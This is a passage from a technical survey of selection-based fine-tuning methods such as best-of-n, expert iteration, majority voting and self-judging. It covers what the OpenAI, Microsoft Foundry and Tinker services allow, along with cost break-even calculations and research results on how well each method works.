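The companies behind those pipelines own the weights they train, but outside developers mostly rent a model, so how much of this work they can do depends on what the provider sells. A service that trains on uploaded examples is enough for several rounds of expert iteration. Developers who can only buy answers have to pay for several per prompt and use the best, train a different model on the best answers, or improve the prompt.

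### Expert iteration by upload

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service that fine-tunes OpenAI's models and a few open-weight ones. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a text file with one conversation per line, picks a model and starts a job. A developer can therefore run expert iteration as a series of supervised fine-tuning jobs. In each round, they score and select answers on their own computers, upload the selected answers for fine-tuning, and deploy the finished model to generate the next round's samples.

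The service doesn't score the samples, so the developer can use any reward they can run or pay for, including a panel of doctors or a test that takes all night. Foundry accepts training files with as few as 10 examples, and Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones.

Each new job can start from the original model or from the one the last job produced. Microsoft allows the second option only for OpenAI's models. This restriction is minor, since Singh and colleagues' experiments favoured going back to the original.

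The number of rounds is a bigger problem. Training takes minutes to hours, and a job may first have to wait in a queue. Chaudhry's GRPO runs drew new samples 300 times. If a round takes four hours from start to finish, 300 rounds would take 50 days. A handful of rounds is more realistic, but Chaudhry's three rounds closed only about 30% of the gap with GRPO.

Sampling from a tuned model also costs more than sampling from a standard one, because Microsoft charges for hosting by the hour, whether or not anyone uses the model. Microsoft has also offered a developer tier that charges only for tokens and hosts a tuned model free for 24 hours. That should be long enough to generate one round's answers, so the tier is a cheaper option for the models in the middle of the chain.

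### What the developer cannot set or see

Foundry lets the developer choose the batch size, the number of passes over the file, a random seed and a learning-rate multiplier. The service multiplies the model's pre-training learning rate by this multiplier, for which Microsoft recommends values from 0.02 to 0.2. OpenAI doesn't publish the pre-training rates of its models, so a developer can double or halve the learning rate but can't set it to the 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ used in the published recipes. Microsoft says it trains with LoRA, but the developer can't choose the size of the matrices that LoRA adds.

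A developer can set the batch size, which usually gets less attention than it deserves. Foundry's default is 0.2% of the examples. For the 3,014 answers in the worked budget, that means batches of 6 and about 500 updates per pass, nearly all of them made after the model has changed from the version that wrote the answers. The maximum batch size of 256 gives 12 updates per pass. These updates are less noisy, and the model changes fewer times during the pass, but 12 updates may be too few to learn much at a low learning rate. Nobody has published a comparison for selected samples, so a developer would have to try both.

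Foundry saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each pass and keeps the three most recent. In a job with five passes, the first two checkpoints are gone by the time the job ends. If overfitting began after the first pass, the developer has to pay for the job again. Asking for three passes or fewer avoids this.

During training, the service reports the loss and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, on both training and validation data. It doesn't report reward or KL divergence. A model can get better at predicting the selected answers without getting better at solving new problems, so the customer has to sample from the finished model and score the results to find out whether it solves new problems better.

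In a conversation with several turns, the developer can give each of the model's messages a weight of 0 or 1, and messages with a weight of 0 don't count in the loss. Slinko and colleagues used the same masking to remove harmful steps from failed agent runs, so a developer can apply their method by setting these weights in the uploaded data, at least where each step is a separate message.

A developer can't set weights between 0 and 1, but can get much the same effect by repeating examples. For the Copernicus question, the developer could upload four copies of the answer that scored 1.0, three of the one that scored 0.75, two of the one that scored 0.5 and none of the false one. The first update then points in the same direction as REINFORCE's, apart from details of how the service averages over tokens. Repeating examples can't produce a negative weight, so the developer still needs DPO to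 push the model away from bad answers.

### Hosted reinforcement learning: the case of o4-mini

From 2025 until October 2026, OpenAI let customers run reinforcement learning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with these types of grader:

| Grader | What it scored | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Whether the answer matched a reference | Needs an answer with one correct form |
| Text similarity | How closely the answer resembled a reference | Resemblance is not correctness |
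| Model | Anything that a prompt could describe | Only certain OpenAI models, and never one that the customer had tuned |
| Python | Anything that a short program could compute | No internet, few software packages, no calls to a model |
| Combination | A formula over several of the above | Each part keeps its own restriction |

This covers many tasks with one question and one answer, but it left out some common needs. The service did not allow grading by people, by another company's model, or by a program that needed a large test environment. It also handled only single-turn tasks, so the model could not practise holding a conversation with a customer, or fixing code by running it, reading the error and trying again.

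A developer who does their own sampling and selection can run the whole conversation, have an expert judge the outcome, and upload the conversations that went well. But o4-mini accepted no supervised uploads, and Microsoft lists reinforcement learning as its only training method. The selected answers had to go into a different model, such as GPT-4.1. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw reasoning from customers, so the other model could learn only from the final answers, which leave out much of what makes a reasoning model good.

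In an example log from OpenAI's guide, the service sampled and graded about 500 answers in one training step, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each. The step took 12 minutes, including almost 4 for sampling and almost 7 for updating the weights. At that pace, the job's 20 steps would take about four hours. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training in 2025, so the job would have cost around $400, plus the cost of tokens for any model that did the grading. Small jobs were cheap but slow. One with only 14 training prompts took two hours, although the training itself should have taken about 20 minutes. By default, customers could start only four jobs a day.

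OpenAI told customers the average reward from each grader and how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. It described the training only as "policy-gradient updates". The service saved a checkpoint at every validation step and kept the three with the highest validation reward. This is more useful than keeping the latest three if the grader is right. A later section covers what happens when a provider's graders fit the task poorly.

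After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocked it from deployment if too many answers in any category failed. This is unlikely to affect a single training job unless its subject is sensitive. But in a chain of jobs, one blocked model ends the chain because it can't generate the next round's samples.

Microsoft's version of the service goes further. By April 2026, it supported tool calls and graders that run at a web endpoint (Microsoft, 2026). A customer who controls the endpoint can in principle put any model or test environment behind it. Microsoft still recommends string matching or code wherever the task allows, because these graders are cheaper and always give the same score to the same answer.

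Microsoft also advises against using reinforcement learning for style or tone, and recommends prompting or supervised fine-tuning instead. Selecting samples and uploading them for supervised fine-tuning suits these jobs, because a developer can usually recognise the right tone in a sample more easily than they can write a rule for it.

### What is on sale in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to everyone. It stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. Eight days later, on January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every model customers have tuned from them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

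Microsoft runs many of the same models on a later schedule. According to its June 2026 list of retirement dates, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the trained models until October 2027. New customers lost the option when the original models retired in October 2026. Microsoft made reinforcement learning on the newer GPT-5 available in May 2026, but only to customers it approves. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), the company's November round-up, also listed training among its updates, so Microsoft doesn't seem to be following OpenAI out of the fine-tuning business.

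| Service | Models | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, uploads | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | o4-mini | Nobody since October 23, 2026 |
| Microsoft, uploads | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft, uploads | Four open-weight models, from Ministral 3B to Llama 3.3 70B | Any customer, as a preview |
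| Microsoft, reinforcement learning | o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft, reinforcement learning | GPT-5 | Approved customers |
| Tinker, gradient steps | Open-weight models | Any customer |

Other large cloud companies sell similar services. In December 2025, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, its platform for renting models, starting with its own Nova 2 Lite. Customers could write the grader as code or as instructions to a judging model. Google has offered supervised tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform since 2024.

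Regardless of accuracy, selecting samples has the advantage that the developer keeps the training file, prompts and scores after shutdowns like these. The developer can then use the file to train another model, if the provider's terms allow. Hosted reinforcement learning on o4-mini produced weights that stayed on OpenAI's computers, and developers lost them in October. Customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 can get some of the same protection by sampling widely from it before January 14 and keeping the best answers. DeepSeek and Tencent did much the same when they moved skills from a reinforcement-learned model into a fresh one.

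### Gradient steps on open-weight models

With an open-weight model, a developer can avoid most of these restrictions by using Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for running individual gradient steps.

On Tinker, a developer might sample eight answers to each of 64 prompts, score the 512 answers on their own computer, compute gradients for the correct ones, update the weights once, and start again with samples from the updated model. They don't have to upload a file or deploy a tuned model between rounds, so running 300 rounds is no longer a problem. Sampling from the updated model each round also avoids stale samples, which were the best-supported explanation for selection's shortfall in Chaudhry's experiments.

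With that loop in place, the developer can move from RAFT to the core of GRPO by changing only the weights on the answers. They might still prefer selection because it is simple and has fewer ways to go wrong, but they no longer need it as a substitute for GRPO.

Developers can also train models on multi-turn tasks, because their own program runs the task. According to Thinking Machines' launch announcement, a Berkeley group used Tinker for reinforcement learning with several agents that call tools over many turns. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained Qwen3-32B on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to use models safely when they may not be trustworthy.

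Tinker trains models of one billion to more than a trillion parameters, but only with LoRA, which lets many customers' jobs share the same hardware. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full training for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning. The choice of model is a more serious restriction, because a developer who needs a particular closed model can't get its gradients from Tinker or anyone else.

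### Training another model on selected answers

Some providers sell access only to a model's answers. A developer can still use best-of-n with these models, but should first estimate how much there is to gain, using Monteiro Paes and colleagues' estimator.

The developer can also train a different model on the selected answers. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, did this for a voice assistant that was supposed to talk naturally rather than like an encyclopedia. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and then rephrase each answer in a conversational tone. The reward was the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on the average length of the sentences and words. Gemini got up to three attempts to simplify any answer that scored below 75, and the researchers discarded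 the answer if the third attempt failed. They also rejected questions that were too similar to earlier ones.

They kept 10,000 pairs, set aside 1,000 for validation, and trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest. They also uploaded the same data to OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, matching the settings as closely as the service allowed. They counted a response as conversational if it scored at least 60. The untrained models consistently failed to respond conversationally, even when the prompt told them to. With suitable settings, 100 examples were enough for the small Llama model to pass more than 90% of the time, and using more than 1,000 brought little further improvement. Training did not make the content worse, since the responses became more similar in meaning to the reference answers.

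The result shows that a model's style can be changed with little data, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works. Marquardt and Brule used the same formula to select the answers and to judge the trained models, and a formula that counts syllables doesn't distinguish natural speech from a string of short, flat sentences. The comparison with prompting used ordinary instructions rather than optimised ones. The answers also came from Gemini, a stronger model than Llama 3.2 1B, so Llama was learning by imitating Gemini as well as from the selection.

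OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar restriction. A company that trains a general assistant on such output is clearly taking a risk. A narrow model, such as one that answers the phone for a hotel, hardly competes with ChatGPT, but many cases fall in between, and it is better to check before training. A developer can avoid this problem by staying within one provider's service. For example, Microsoft supports the whole process for OpenAI's models, from storing GPT-4o's answers to training GPT-4.1 mini on them and grading the results.

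### Improving the prompt instead

A developer with sampling access can also search for a better prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The best-known recent method is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). GEPA runs the system on a few examples, then gives a language model the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. The language model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

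GEPA builds on prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation example, rather than always using the one with the highest average score. An idea that helps with one unusual kind of question can therefore be kept long enough to combine with others. Like best-of-n, this is a form of selection, but it selects prompts rather than answers.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on four tasks, using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. GEPA scored about 10 points higher on average and up to about 20 points higher on one task, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the samples. This is likely because GEPA gets more information from each sample. It can use a written explanation that the answer cited the wrong document, for example, while GRPO receives only a number.

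GRPO used 24,000 samples per task, about as many as in Chaudhry's runs but far fewer than companies use to train reasoning models, so it may overtake GEPA with more training. A prompt can also only draw out what the model can already do. Still, GEPA needs the least access of any method here, and it makes sense to try it before paying for training. The improved prompt is useful even if training follows, because it produces better samples to select from.

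At $2.50 per million input tokens, an extra 2,000 tokens of instructions add half a cent to the cost of every answer. Fine-tuning can remove that cost if the developer samples answers using the long instructions, then trains the model on those answers with the instructions left out.

### When training pays for itself

Best-of-n costs n times as much as a single answer, every time. Training costs a lot once and then one answer at a time. If a single answer costs c and the whole round of sampling and training costs F, training becomes the cheaper choice after

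F / ((n − 1) · c)

answers. Scoring costs make best-of-n more expensive and bring the break-even point closer. A higher price per token for the tuned model pushes it further away.

Take the earlier worked budget, in which a developer samples 8 million tokens and trains twice on a file of 1.8 million. CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026), a page from a price-comparison site, puts OpenAI's training prices between $3 and $25 per million tokens. At $25, the training costs $90. If output costs $10 per million tokens, the samples cost another $80, so F is $170. A 500-token answer costs half a cent. Suppose also that hosting the tuned model costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day:

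| Alternative to the tuned model | Saving per answer | Answers needed to recover $170 | Answers a day needed to cover hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | $0.005 | 34,000 | 9,600 |
| Best-of-4 | $0.015 | 11,300 | 3,200 |
| Best-of-16 | $0.075 | 2,300 | 640 |

The first row is a fairer comparison than the last. The last row matches the 16 answers per prompt that the developer sampled for training, but it would apply only if one answer from the tuned model were as good as the best of 16 from the original, and the evidence is that it usually isn't. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own right answers raised its single-attempt score on MATH only to roughly what the original model would achieve with two attempts and a perfect verifier. Based on the first row, a service needs nearly 10,000 questions a day just to cover the hosting cost.

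Hosting therefore matters much more than the price of training. Microsoft's half-price training tier, which runs on spare capacity, would save this developer $45 once, less than one day's hosting. Sharing a deployment helps more. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026) announced a preview of a feature that serves several LoRA adapters from the same hardware. If ten equally busy models shared the $48 daily hosting cost, each would need 960 questions a day instead of 9,600.

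The calculation applies only if the developer can score answers to new questions, which best-of-n requires. If the only reliable reward is an answer key, the choice for new questions is between the tuned model and a single answer from the original, regardless of traffic. Best-of-n may also be too slow. The n answers can be generated in parallel, but the user has to wait for the slowest one and then for the scoring.

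### Which method learns more from the same number of labels

Cost aside, a developer with a limited number of labelled examples could use them to train the model to answer or to train a reward model to choose among answers. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two mathematically for models that write strings of T bits, one bit at a time. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on m correct strings. Best-of-n trains a reward model on m strings that the base model wrote, each labelled right or wrong, and then uses it to choose among n new ones.

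They bound the probability that best-of-n returns a wrong answer. When rewards are only right or wrong, the bound is essentially

2nε + (1 − α)ⁿ,

where ε is the reward model's error rate on the base model's samples and α is the lowest probability, over all prompts, that the base model answers correctly. The second term is the risk that none of the n answers is right, and it shrinks with every draw. The first term grows, because each extra answer is another chance for the reward model to fall for a wrong one. With ε = 0.5% and α = 30%, the bound is 22% for n = 5, 13% for n = 10 and 50% for n = 50. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the bound illustrates why more draws can eventually hurt.

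When the reward model can fit the labels perfectly, Somerstep and colleagues get their guarantees by setting the number of draws, n, to ln m / −ln(1 − α), where m is the number of labels and α is the probability that the base model is right. With 1,000 labels, that is 10 draws if the base model is right half the time and 135 if it is right 5% of the time. Best-of-n therefore takes much more computation when the base model rarely succeeds.

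Which method needs fewer labels depends on the situation:

| Situation | Supervised fine-tuning | Best-of-n with a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the ideal way of answering, and each prompt has one training answer | Error shrinks like (ln T)/m | Error can shrink as slowly as T · (ln m)/m if only the final bit counts |
| The model can't represent it | May never succeed, even with unlimited data | Approaches a success rate limited by the reward model's smallest possible error |
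| The model can represent it, but the training answers vary | May need a number of examples proportional to T | The number needed does not grow with T |

Supervised fine-tuning does better in the first situation because every bit of a correct string provides training signal. The reward model gets only one label per string, and has to learn from it how T successive choices led to the final bit. For long answers the difference could be large. However, the proof that length can hurt best-of-n is fairly weak in practical terms. It constructs a case in which, with too few labels, the error is at least 0.4% with a probability of at least one in sixteen.

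In the second situation, the problem is that the model is trained to predict each bit from the correct earlier bits, but when it answers, it has to predict from its own. After one mistake, it may be in a position that training never covered. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with only two candidate models, one that always gets the final bit right and one that never does. Supervised fine-tuning picks the one that never does, because that model matches the example strings better bit by bit.

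The third situation is the closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. When a developer samples solutions and keeps those with correct final answers, the solutions differ in wording, order and method, so training partly teaches the model to imitate differences that don't affect the answer. Somerstep and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, with fewer than about (T/2) · ln K examples, where K is the number of candidate models, there is at least a one in four chance that the trained model is right only half the time.

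Somerstep and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure partly explains a well-known result from 2021. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 models on the maths problems of GSM8K and found that, with enough training problems, using a trained verifier to choose among many solutions beat fine-tuning the model to write one. Somerstep and colleagues infer that even the 175-billion-parameter model may not have been able to fit the training solutions perfectly. They expect supervised fine-tuning to become more competitive as models become more flexible, particularly for tasks with long answers.

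These results concern bit strings and the worst cases the researchers could construct, so a developer can't use them to predict how many examples a real task will need. They also assume that best-of-n has to learn its reward from labels. When a program can check the answers, ε is zero and best-of-n needs no labels. The main reason to train is then to avoid generating n samples for every answer.

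## What can selection achieve without labelled training data?

Selection removes the need for example answers, because the model generates its own. It still needs prompts and a way to tell better answers from worse ones. For a maths problem, the correct final number is enough, which is much easier to collect than a worked solution. For a programming task, a set of tests is enough. A developer who has neither can pick the model's most common answer, use the model to grade its own answers, or train a reward model on a limited number of expert opinions. These substitutes can work well, but they are least reliable when the model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

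### The chance of finding a correct answer

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then n independent samples include at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate p | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | Average samples per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 10 |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | Nearly 100% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% | 1,000 |

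At half a cent per answer, the price in the earlier cost example, one correct answer costs 25 cents at a 2% success rate and $5 at 0.1%. If the success rate is zero, no amount of sampling helps, and reinforcement learning has the same limit. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted to train small models on graph puzzles, but the models solved none of them in 16 attempts, so they had to use larger models.

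A low success rate also makes the kept answers less trustworthy. If a model solves a problem properly once in 1,000 attempts and reaches the right number through faulty reasoning once in 100, a verifier that checks only the final number will keep ten faulty solutions for every sound one. This can limit how much a model improves on new problems, as Rahman and colleagues found when they trained models on just eight maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B soon got nearly all eight right, but often with reasoning that didn't support the answer. It gained 11 points on new problems from MATH, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose reasoning was sounder, gained 30.

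### Getting past a success rate near zero

The simplest way around the limit is to have a stronger model write the answers, if the developer can afford one and its terms of use allow it. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint, as in STaR, requires only an answer key, but the model may then write solutions that work backwards from the answer.

Another option is to train on easier prompts first and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 2% would cut the number of samples needed per success by a factor of 20. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, though, training only on easy problems clearly improved results on a test of mixed difficulty with GRPO, but improved them little or not at all with selection. Developers who try this should measure the success rate on the hard prompts after each round, since progress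 on the easy ones may not transfer.

A model can also revise its failed answers. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 10,000 questions once each, and it got about half right. They then added "Let me rephrase the above solution" to the end of each correct answer and "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" to the end of each wrong one. The model wrote three continuations of each answer, and the researchers kept about 6,000 of the continuations that ended in the correct answer.

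They fine-tuned the model on each of these in two ways. In the first, the input was the question and the first attempt, and the model learned to write the revision. In the second, the input was only the question, and the model learned to write the whole sequence, including any mistake and its correction. Both methods use ordinary training examples, which a developer could upload to a commercial service.

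A second stage requires control over gradient steps. The model answers a new question, and a frozen copy of it receives the answer and whether it was right. The model is then trained to match the copy's next-token probabilities at each token of the answer, so a single right-or-wrong result provides feedback on every token.

The table shows average accuracy on eight maths and programming benchmarks:

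| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Revisions, first stage only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Revisions, both stages | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Training on revisions beat ordinary selection by more than three points on both models, and it used 40,000 samples instead of 60,000. Some of that gain probably came from longer answers. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen's answers grew from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500 after the first stage. But the second stage brought them back down to 3,500 while accuracy kept rising, so length can't explain the whole gain. GRPO may have ranked low because it was trained for only one pass through 15,000 questions.

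Revision helps a model less when it has not been trained to revise. When He and colleagues told the original Qwen model whether its AIME answer was right and asked it to try again, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.7%. After the first stage of training, the same procedure raised it from 66.7% to 71.7%.

### Whose answers to train on

He and colleagues also compared sources of training answers on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, using Qwen2.5-7B. For most sources they sampled several answers to each of 8,000 puzzles and kept correct ones:

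| Source of the training answers | Examples | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| The model's own revisions, unfiltered | 6,500 | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| The model's own answers, filtered | 6,200 | 55.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 70B, filtered | 6,500 | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 5,400 | 61.7% | 77.5% |
| The model's own revisions, filtered | 5,900 | 63.0% | 81.0% |
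| A copy of the model already trained by GRPO, unfiltered | 6,500 | 88.3% | 91.9% |

Selecting from the model's own answers raised its accuracy by 14 points without any example solutions. Filtering the revisions added 10 points, even though it removed fewer than a tenth of the examples.

He and colleagues conclude that on-policy data beats data from other models, and that matching the model's own way of writing matters more than the quality of the teacher. The table doesn't support this very well. The model's own filtered answers are the most clearly on-policy source, and they did worse than answers from Llama or GPT-4o. The answers that led to the 88% came from a copy of the model that reinforcement learning had already changed, so they were not samples from the model trained on them.

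That copy was also the best teacher for this task. It solved 91% of puzzles in one attempt, whereas GPT-4o solved only 67.5% of the training puzzles in five attempts. Its answers could cover puzzles that were missing from the other sources' training files because those sources never solved them. A fair test of on-policy data would use correct answers from different models to the same puzzles. The 88% does show that ordinary fine-tuning can transfer most of what reinforcement learning has achieved, as DeepSeek's and Tencent's pipelines also suggest, but someone has to run the reinforcement learning first.

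### Letting the answers vote

Without an answer key, a developer can treat the most common final answer to a question as the correct one and keep the solutions that reach it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) notes that earlier researchers improved models by fine-tuning on such solutions, typically in a single round.

The usual justification for majority voting, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that if each sample is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. At a 60% success rate, the majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time. The right answer can often win with far less than half the votes, because wrong answers are scattered. But if 30% of samples give the right answer and 35% agree on the same wrong one, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.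 *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of a question's most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

If a model learned from each question separately, voting could only strengthen the answers it already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that voting can do more because every training step combines the gradients of many questions. In their measurements, with batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

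Wrong labels therefore do serious harm only if many of them push the model the same way. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size mostly cancel, so their total is about ten times a single error, rather than the hundred times it would be if they were identical. Correct labels do push the model in a shared direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by comparing the update from each kind of label with the update from correct labels. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they point in opposing directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

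| Labels | Share of answers labelled wrongly | Agreement with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

Errors that followed a rule did serious damage, though the same number of random errors did no harm. Voting works well when a model's mistakes are unrelated from one question to the next, but it would probably work badly on a subject where a single misconception affects many of the model's answers.

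Even so, correct labels gave better results than voting. After 20 training steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, voting had raised single-attempt accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 24 points, and correct labels by 26. The difference was larger when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Accuracy was then 74.7% for the untrained model, 77.2% after training with voting, and 84.5% after training with correct labels.

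Longer training runs have had worse results. Rahman and colleagues found that voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it converged on a single output and its samples always agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on maths problems, including Qwen2.5-3B, though a variant that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable.

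Rahman and colleagues got voting to work on Llama 3.2 3B by first fine-tuning it on 43,500 solutions with detailed reasoning. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the improvement larger. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without the reasoning did not work. So a model may be able to learn without labels only after training on many good examples.

All of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and selection could work better or worse. In reinforcement learning, the labels change as the model changes, so the model can get a higher reward just by making its answers agree. Selection prevents this within a round because the labels in the training file are fixed. But a developer usually trains on the file several times, which repeats any wrong labels, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may then accumulate. They also found that, later in training, votes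 from the untrained model produced much less useful updates than votes from the current model. The safest course is probably to run few rounds, collect new votes for each, and drop questions on which the samples disagree widely.

### The model as its own judge

Voting needs answers that can match, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. For these, a developer can have the model grade its own answers, then train it on the ones it rates highest. Researchers call models trained this way self-rewarding.

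In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much such grading can help by comparing the average quality of a model's answers before and after the model selects among them. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when grading, accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 32% of all samples and accepted wrong answers make up 30%, so about 52% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 12 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was.

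They sampled 128 answers to each question from base models released up to 2024 and had each model judge its own. The table shows two of the tasks, trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before selection | Gain from selection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 at most |
| Trivia | Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 at most |
| Sudoku | Qwen2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
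| Sudoku | Qwen2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model can judge answers better than it generates them when checking an answer is easier than finding it and the model can carry out the check. Checking a finished Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't do this reliably. The larger model could, and selection nearly tripled its accuracy. Trivia answers usually can't be worked out, so a model that doesn't know who wrote a book has no separate way to check a name it has just suggested.

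On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, the gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pre-training computation. This growth appeared only with some ways of asking for the judgement. Having the model reason before giving a score was more dependable than using the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Each of three methods alone improved the answers of Qwen2 72B by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three improved them by 3.7 points.

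In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a larger gap for factual knowledge. They taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could answer the matching question. When training moved on to other subjects, their ability to answer also declined much faster than their ability to recognise correct statements.

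This doesn't necessarily contradict the trivia results, because Davidson and colleagues gave the model the statements to judge. In selection, the model has to produce the right answer itself before it can recognise it. If it recognises a fact but almost never states it, there are almost no correct answers to select. Selection could help only once the model occasionally gives the right answer.

Davidson and colleagues also taught the models that some facts had changed. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A developer who uses such a model to filter answers about a company's current prices, for example, could train it on outdated answers.

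### Why self-judgement stalls

Song and colleagues repeatedly sampled, judged and fine-tuned on the GSM8K maths problems, using Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The models also solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each, as happened in several of the earlier experiments with correct labels. ReST-EM overfitted in later rounds even with an answer key, so correct labels don't guarantee continued progress, but a model that judges itself has the additional problem of this shrinking gap.

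Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers perfectly. If the judge's errors are random, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.6, and accuracy rises from 40% to 52%, 63% and then 73%. If the judge always makes the same errors, accuracy stops at 52%, because after the first round the model gives only answers that the judge accepts.

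Wrong answers that the judge accepts rise from 30% of the original samples to 48% after training, while right answers that it rejects disappear. A model's judgements and answers come from the same weights, so they are likely to share mistakes, and the real outcome is probably closer to the second case than the first. The judge can also be too lenient to be useful. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

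Using a different model as the judge can help. Song and colleagues kept the answering model fixed and found that the gap grew as they used larger models to judge. A separate judge brings in outside information, but a larger one takes more compute. A developer should check any gain against a few known correct answers. In these experiments, fine-tuning also taught two of the models the expected answer format, so they improved by more than the quality of the selected answers could explain.

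### Reward models from a limited number of expert opinions

For some tasks, experts can judge an answer well but have time to judge only a few. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much models can learn from so few judgements. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Larger Claude models stood in for the experts, writing a detailed critique of each answer and then scoring it out of 100.

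Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton wanted to achieve the same gains with fewer. They had a copy of the small model do the routine scoring, trained the policy on its scores, and periodically collected new expert critiques to correct it. The table gives the share of the full gain that each method achieved:

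| How the small judge learned the expert's standards | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It received the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| It received a rubric based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
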